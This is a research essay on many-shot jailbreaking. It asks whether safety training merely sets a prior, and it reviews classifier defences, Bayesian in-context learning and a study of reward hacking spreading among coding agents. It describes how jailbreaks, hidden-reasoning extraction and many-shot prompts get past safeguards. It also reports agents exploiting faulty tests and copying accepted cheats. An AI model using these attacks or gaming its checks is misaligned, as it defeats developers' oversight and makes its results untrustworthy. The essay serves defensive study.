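Tests with human attackers provide some evidence that more reasoning time makes a model harder to jailbreak. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules by any method they liked, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest, although the three settings in between hardly differed.

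Longer reasoning makes every reply slower and more expensive. Unlike most defences, though, it also tends to improve the answers to ordinary questions.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (July 2025) revisited whether longer reasoning makes models more robust. They tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens, but did not test many-shot prompts. Longer reasoning helped against malicious instructions hidden in a document. QwQ-32B ignored these about 35 per cent of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75 per cent with the longest. Longer reasoning made almost no difference for plain harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent of them at every length.

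Wu and colleagues also point out that these gains assume the user never sees the reasoning. When they searched the reasoning itself for harmful content, the models did worse the longer they reasoned. On harmful requests, the share of cases without such content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Their explanation is simple probability. If each token carries at least a small chance *p* of being harmful, the chance that a harmful token appears somewhere in *L* tokens is at least

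1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000.

Part of the decline therefore occurs because a longer text has more places where something harmful can appear. The decline still matters for harmful requests, because the reasoning may contain usable instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning reduces that risk but does not remove it. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which attackers made o1-preview and o1-mini each reveal hidden reasoning at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding the reasoning also does not stop an agent from misusing software tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this, one Phi-4 model resisted malicious instructions 100 per cent of the time with short reasoning and about 87 per cent of the time with long reasoning.

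### Classifiers that check prompts and replies

A classifier is a separate system that judges whether a prompt or reply is harmful and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. A language model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The examples include translations, paraphrases and long-context attacks.

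The output classifier estimates, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the reply stops if the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks it mitigates. It probably works because the in-context examples change what the main model writes, but the classifier receives only the reply, so the examples cannot change how it scores that reply.

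Kim and colleagues doubt that prompt-based defences, such as detectors and protective instructions, suit long contexts, because harmless examples also led to harmful answers in their experiments. They did not test any such defence. A detector that looks for harmful examples could well miss a prompt made of harmless ones, but an output classifier would still check the harmful reply.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was more practical. In automated tests, the model refused over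 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with classifiers and 14 per cent without them. The classifiers led it to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and required 23.7 per cent more computation.

Those rates are for jailbreaks in general, so they do not show how protection changes with the number of shots. The classifiers also cover a narrow range of subjects that excludes insults and discrimination, which account for much of the many-shot evidence.

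*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces the computation needed by checking in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that runs on the main model's internal activity with little computation, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a full classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The combined system refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and adds about a fortieth as much computation as running a single large classifier on every exchange. Testers also found serious weaknesses in it about 43 per cent less often. The probe may be less reliable on many-shot prompts, because harmful examples shift the internal activity it uses. An output classifier that checks only the reply does not have this problem.

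### What developers report about current models

OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, in which the company looks for misuse after it has happened and acts against it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that, according to Anthropic, detect misuse and jailbreak attempts and stop the main model from responding. A review of the next version's documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with classifiers added only to Fable.

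This arrangement makes outside tests harder to interpret. If a many-shot prompt fails against Fable, the model may have refused or a classifier may have intervened, and only a refusal would be evidence about how safety training changed the weights.

The layers also affect innocent users. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic's safeguards route a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users of Fable 5 must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

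The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the classifiers and other production safeguards, so the results are more informative about the weights than about defences outside them. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. In another, an automated attacker adapts its approach over several turns, and the card reports how often the model withstands all of *n* attempts. Neither test measures many-shot jailbreaking, and *n* is the number of separate attacks, not the number of examples in one prompt. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

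Independent testing shows large differences between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts "universal" jailbreaks, meaning those that succeed more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Neither a random search nor one guided by experts found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 had many. A jailbreak that worked 70 per cent of the time would not count, so some attacks may still work on a model that scores zero. The published totals also don't measure how any of these models responds to a growing number of examples.

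Nobody seems to have published a curve extending to hundreds of shots for any of these newer models. The multimodal study described earlier tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, but with at most 12 examples. Meta said in 2024 that it had neutralised prompts of up to 256 shots. The most detailed public figures for a leading company's own model are still those for Claude 2.0, which was released in 2023. Testing a current model without its classifiers, at every length from one shot to a full context window, would show whether newer training has flattened the curve or only raised its starting point.

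## Is trained refusal only a prior? The argument and its objections

Some researchers think that training can never do more than raise the starting point. On this view, a model's refusal is only a prior, a default that holds until the prompt supplies enough evidence against it, and a long enough prompt always can. The argument has four premises:

1. Models respond to the examples in a prompt roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would.
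2. Safety training lowers the prior for harmful behaviour but doesn't change what the shots teach.
3. A long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour whose probability is above zero.
4. A run of harmful exchanges is evidence that the assistant in this conversation complies with harmful requests.

If all four are true, enough shots will overwhelm refusal in any model. The premises come from different places and need separate tests.

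### Do models update like Bayesians?

The curve fits can't settle whether trained refusal is only a prior, because curves without a prior fit about as well as Bayesian ones. Arora and colleagues also note that current models may not be able to do exact Bayesian reasoning about everything on the web, though they could still approximate it.

A more direct test looks for something every Bayesian reasoner must do. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the martingale property, which applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. It requires that

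P(next flip is heads | data) = P(a later flip is heads | data)

even if the reasoner has to imagine the flips in between. Suppose someone who uses Laplace's rule has seen one flip, which came up heads, and so gives the next flip a probability of 2/3. This person now imagines the next flip and predicts the one after it. An imagined head raises the prediction to 3/4, and an imagined tail lowers it to 1/2. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2), which is 2/3 again. It has not moved, because imagining a flip provides no information. If a model's average prediction drifts as it generates its own data, it is treating its inventions as evidence.

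Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin flips to models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100, more models fell outside that range. All but one of the models clearly failed a similar test on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test on invented patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

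Their results rule out exact Bayesian updating in those models, but they are less relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, where a person supplies the examples and the model generates only the last answer. Order also matters in a conversation, unlike in a series of coin flips. For example, an assistant that starts politely and turns abusive differs from one that starts abusively and calms down.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests. They measured how much worse the models' predictions were than an ideal Bayesian's, in bits, where predicting a fair coin has a loss of one bit per flip. After 256 observations of a two-way outcome, and with slight smoothing of the model's probabilities, the gap was 0.020 bits for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones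 than to simple frequency counts, especially after few observations. On a harder task with pairs of numbers, the 7B model's gap was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. "Roughly Bayesian" is therefore a fair description of these models on simple tasks with plenty of data.

The argument needs the evidence from the shots to add up without limit, but it doesn't need exact Bayesian updating. A Bayesian-looking curve doesn't guarantee that the evidence is unlimited. In the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, the nth example adds A × n^(−α) to the log-odds. The total eventually outweighs any prior if α is 1 or less, but has a ceiling if α is greater than 1. With A = 1 and α = 1.5, infinitely many examples add only 2.6, so a model that starts at log-odds of −6 would never give the harmful answer more than about 3 per cent of the time.

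Claude 2.0's log-odds for deceptive requests rose by about the same amount each time the number of shots doubled, which corresponds to an α of about 1. That value is the boundary between having a ceiling and not having one, so the data up to 205 shots can't show which is the case.

### Does safety training leave the effect of the shots alone?

The best support for this premise is that Anil and colleagues found their training raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery then removed most of the slope from Llama 3.1 8B. If the flat slope is what it seems to be, their result refutes the premise as a claim about all possible training, though the premise may still describe what developers usually achieve.

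A model can retain a behaviour that no longer appears in tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Remedies include mixing in harmless data and training further on harmless data afterwards. Models treated in these ways could look well behaved in ordinary evaluations, but they misbehaved again when the prompts contained cues from the original fine-tuning.

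Those models learned to misbehave through changes to their weights, so the comparison with many-shot prompts is indirect. The comparison is still a good reason to test a flattened model on formats and topics far from its training before concluding that harmful examples no longer affect it.

### Can a long enough prompt elicit any behaviour?

The third premise comes from a theorem that Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a year before Anthropic published its measurements. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

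P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

Here w is the prior weight on the ill-behaved component. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight w is above zero.
- The ill-behaved component has an average score below some negative number γ after every possible prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However long the text so far, each further sentence from the ill-behaved component adds on average more than β to the log-odds in its favour.

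Given these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or below, and its length in sentences is no more than about

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof uses a prompt made of text that the ill-behaved component would generate. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of that component by at least e^β on average, just as each late bus multiplied the commuter's odds by four.

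The length depends on the logarithm of w, so making the bad component much rarer helps very little. Rough estimates for Llama models put log(1/w) between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives at most about seven sentences. Cutting w by a further factor of 1,000 adds at most one or two sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and releasing only the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

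Wolf and colleagues also tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract a model's components, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable as a stand-in for P₋. As the original model received more text from the copy, its replies became more like the copy's, and the shift took about three sentences. A standard protective instruction delayed it by about one sentence. The same experiment on the base model gave a β only a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to bring out.

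The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but the assumptions require more. Suppose a model inserts an insult in one sentence out of every thousand, whatever the prompt contains. Every string of insults has a probability above zero, yet no prompt can raise the rate. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no part of it stays ill-behaved after every prompt. Real models respond to their prompts, but training that flattens the slope makes their response to harmful examples more like this model's. The premise is therefore false as stated, and measurement is needed to tell whether the theorem covers a given model.

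Even where the assumptions hold, the required prompt has to fit into the context window. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on prompt length could act as a guardrail. Given the earlier crossover figures, a low prior could protect a model across a million-token window only if later examples add much less evidence than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues also cover the case where β shrinks as a power law, which changes how the required length depends on w. The bound is for prompts drawn from the bad component, so it doesn't predict how many ordinary shots a model will withstand, and Claude 2.0 withstood far more than seven sentences of harmful dialogue.

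If the NLL of a one-word harmful answer levels off at a floor K, the typical probability of that answer never rises above e^(−K), however long the prompt. With a floor of 3, the limit is about 5 per cent. The theorem implies that the floor should be no higher than the ill-behaved component's NLL for the answer, which is close to zero if that component nearly always gives it. A clearly positive floor on such an answer would therefore be evidence that the model has not fully shifted to the ill-behaved component. For long answers, K mostly reflects differences in wording, so a harmful-response rate that stops rising well below 100 per cent would be better evidence.

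In a real conversation, the model writes its own replies. The early ones will probably be refusals, and each refusal is evidence for the well-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues show that their guarantee then requires additional user text in proportion to how much the model has written. Invented dialogues avoid this because the model wrote none of the assistant's replies.

### What are the shots evidence of?

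A long run of compliant replies could come from an assistant that complies with everything, or from someone who faked the transcript to manipulate the model. Both explanations predict the shots equally well, so by Bayes' theorem the odds between them stay the same no matter how many shots there are.

In an invented example, the model initially gives 99 per cent weight to the explanation that the conversation is ordinary, 0.99 per cent to a faked transcript and 0.01 per cent to a truly compliant assistant. Each harmful exchange is twice as likely under either of the last two explanations as under the first.

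| Shots | Ordinary conversation | Faked transcript | Compliant assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 0.14% |
| 8 | 28% | 71% | 0.72% |
| 12 | 2% | 97% | 0.98% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 99% | 1.0% |

If the model complies only when it infers that the assistant is truly compliant, its harmful-response rate rises a hundredfold and then stops at 1 per cent, however long the prompt. This is true even though the model is a perfect Bayesian that learns from every shot, and its refusal is a prior in the full technical sense. The early part of its curve would also look like the start of a successful jailbreak, which is another reason to distrust extrapolation from short prompts.

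This is only a possibility, but it would fit several earlier results: the warnings given to Claude 2.0 worked, harmful examples had only a weak effect on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the slope was slightly positive after Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning. In each case, harmful examples seem to have become weaker evidence for compliance, or even evidence against it.

But the two explanations rarely predict exactly the same text, so details that are more common in real conversations than in faked ones will shift the odds between them. Treating every long list of harmful examples as manipulation would also make a model less useful to some people. Someone who wants it to sort abusive messages, for example, may have good reason to put a hundred examples of abuse in the prompt. How well a model can tell legitimate prompts from manipulation is an empirical question, and the answer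 may change as models improve.

### From some models to all models

The phrase "only a prior" can express three claims. The most modest is that refusal behaves like a prior in the models researchers have tested. This is well supported as an approximation, because harmful answers become more likely in a regular way as shots accumulate, and activation steering shifts the whole curve as a change of prior would. But the evidence comes mainly from older or smaller models, and measurements on Llama 3.1 and OLMo show that post-training changed more than the prior.

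Nothing in the evidence supports the much stronger claim that refusal must behave like a prior in any model. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues depends on assumptions that some models may not meet, and a Bayesian reasoner that suspects manipulation can keep refusing indefinitely. Language models are also not Bayesian by design. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to predict as a Bayesian would in controlled settings, and concludes that this ability depends on how developers train them.

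*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) makes the fullest case for the remaining claim, that refusal is therefore shallow. It starts from research suggesting that a model processing a prompt in effect fits a small internal model to the examples in it. If so, learning from a prompt resembles temporary fine-tuning, and a jailbreak makes the model unlearn its safety training for as long as the conversation lasts. Millière cites an experiment in which real fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs produced harmful answers to new questions more than 99 per cent of the time. If the resemblance holds, examples in a prompt should have a similar effect.

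Millière argues that longer context windows make the problem worse by giving an attacker more room, so better safety training only means that the attack needs a longer prompt. The aims of training also conflict, because training a model to be helpful pushes it to comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. Millière concludes that the weakness comes from the same ability that makes models useful, and that developers can't remove the weakness without severely damaging the models' capabilities. Anthropic's measurements, published five months after the paper, confirmed its prediction about long prompts.

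The argument is weakest in its step from a shared mechanism to an unavoidable trade-off. Even if models learn from harmful and useful examples in the same way, training can still affect how they act on what they learn. Ackerman and Panickssery's model lost most of its response to harmful shots but still learned a simple new rule, which suggests that the loss of useful learning could be small. If examples in the prompt act like fine-tuning, a warning or an example of refusal there should also act as temporary safety training. Millière acknowledges that most research on the mechanism used toy models and that the link between usefulness and vulnerability might weaken in larger ones, though there was no compelling evidence for that at the time.

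"Shallow" is a poor description of a prior, because a behaviour can draw on a great deal of what a model has learned and still depend on context. For example, a model will answer an English question in English unless the prompt indicates otherwise. That tendency is also a prior, and a few examples in French can override it, but nobody concludes that the model's English is superficial. The number of shots needed to overcome refusal does not show that refusal is shallow. That would require evidence about how the model produces it.

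### Who is in control during a jailbreak?

Millière judges alignment by a model's outputs alone. By that standard, a model is misaligned if it can be talked into helping with a crime. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control, interpret jailbreaks differently. They write that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", in a sentence quoted in the discussion under *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, a post by Byrnes (2023).

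The researcher Sam Marks, who quoted the sentence, did not see its point. Another commenter explained that a person, not the model, has to carry out the jailbreak, and that person gets what they asked for. On this reading, a successful many-shot prompt shows that models are easy to steer, which is the opposite of pursuing their own aims.

That is a sound objection to one use of the evidence. Someone who fears that AI systems will resist human control can't cite many-shot jailbreaking as an example, because the model in these experiments does what the user wants. But the objection doesn't address misuse, where the user gains control at the expense of the developer and anyone the user then harms. Marks worried mainly about systems much more capable than the smartest humans, and experiments on chat assistants provide little evidence about those either way.

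The reply also assumes that a person chose the contents of the prompt, which was nearly always true in 2023. AI agents now spend hours at a time reading files, web pages and each other's work, and much of this is text that nobody selected in order to influence them.

### Drift without an attacker

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments and 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could pass only by writing code that exploited the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

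Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The next table shows how the number of accepted cheats affected three models.

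| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

For GPT-4.1, most of the effect came from the first cheat, which added about 4.1 to the log-odds; the next two together added about 0.9. Claude 2.0's resistance to policy-breaking requests, by contrast, weakened over dozens of shots. A single cheat may be so effective because it shows the agent how to pass an otherwise impossible test, so repeating it adds little. The agent may also take it as a sign that cheating is allowed. Vaid finds support for both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, but many still copied it after a rejection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

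Other results link the effect to the context rather than a lasting change in the agents, whose weights stayed fixed. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39 against 32 per cent). Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. This setup is closer to a many-shot prompt, where the harmful replies appear to be the model's own.

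Agents can start cheating without an attacker. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in one, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence in the instructions, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

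The same thing has happened outside a designed experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs instead.

Incidents like this are hard to interpret because agents that copy bad behaviour may already have been inclined towards it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about a swarm that shared exploits on a message board, which agents would probably not have found unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The objection applies less to Vaid's experiments, because the researcher decided what many of the agents saw and in some cases changed only the label on an identical cheat.

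The results are also relevant to what models infer from examples. A warning from an honest teammate, which named the faulty test and the rule, cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, warnings worked much less well, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated after one. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, although the same example led other models to cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions other work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference may depend on the task. Every task was also a programming problem with a tempting shortcut, and a model that resists cheating on a test may not resist requests for dangerous help.
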